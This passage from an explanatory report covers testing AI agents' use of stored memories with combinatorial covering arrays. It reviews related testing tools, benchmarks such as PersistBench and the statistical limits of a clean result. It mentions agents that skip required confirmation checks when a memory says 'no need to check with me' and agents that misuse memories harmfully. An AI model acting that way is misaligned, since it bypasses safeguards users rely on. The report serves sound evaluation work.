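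*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026), a related tool, looks for other kinds of errors. It changed the inputs and settings of 16 multi-agent applications and found 61 failures specific to such systems, including agents stuck in a loop. In one video program, a director agent had to make the video and then end the work, but a setting prevented any agent from speaking twice in a row.

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tests whether an agent carries out the checks it should, such as asking for confirmation before a cancellation. The tool learns the agent's workflow by talking to it, without seeing its code. On average, its tests covered 38.8 to 46.0 different checks per agent, with false-alarm rates of 3% to 7%. These tests would work well for testing the permissions in the office plan. A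 tester could run each one with and without a note such as "no need to check with me" and see whether the agent skips the confirmation.

### What evaluators do now

As of early December 2026, no published evaluation appears to apply covering arrays to agent memories. Evaluations usually use a fixed set of cases, each with its own memories, and compare the results with those of an agent that has none. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), for example, uses 91 to 200 cases from the PersistBench benchmark for each type of behavior, and 300 for each of four tasks in MemSyco-Bench. Such cases can show that an agent often misuses memory, but not which combinations of memories remain untested.

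Researchers have used combinatorial tests on other parts of AI systems. Arif and colleagues mention earlier work that covered pairs of realistic changes to a model's inputs, or varied the model's internal representations to create new inputs. Other researchers have counted combinations of active neurons. *M³-Test* notes that later work found higher neuron coverage doesn't always go with finding more defects, so the paper judges a set of tests by the failures they expose. An evaluator who tries covering arrays on agent memories should also judge them by the failures they expose, and compare them with random rows and an adaptive search at equal cost.

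### What a clean result would mean

Suppose the agent passes all 29,000 runs of the plan for pairs. For each of the 40 requests and each pair of values, a failure that occurs in at least a tenth of runs would have appeared with at least 95% probability, provided the judge recognizes every failure. If the judge misses a fifth of failures, this minimum falls to 91%.

The 95% applies to each combination separately. If 20 combinations were harmful, the tests would miss up to one of them on average. The failure rate is also an average over the memories used to represent each value, so the tests could easily miss a failure caused by only one of many health facts.

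If all 27,840 answers were safe, the evaluator could put the failure rate below about 0.01% for the mix of combinations in the plan. The evaluator couldn't assume the same limit for ordinary use, because users don't have those combinations in the same proportions. For example, a quarter of the values in the plan are memories about someone else.

The small number of probes limits the test even more. Even if the 40 probes were a random sample of what users ask, up to 7% of all requests could still lead to such failures, at 95% confidence. Repeating the same probes doesn't lower this figure. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 probes, which would cost $32,625 with 29 versions of the array.

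With only four versions, 300 probes would take 30,000 runs, about the same as the original plan. The chance of exposing a failure that occurs with just one request would drop from about 99% to 45%, but the tests would be more likely to include a request that causes a failure. For an assistant that handles many kinds of tasks, this plan is probably the better use of the money.

A clean result also holds only for the agent version the evaluator tested. The developer could run one version of the array before every release for about $150 and repeat the full plan after larger changes.
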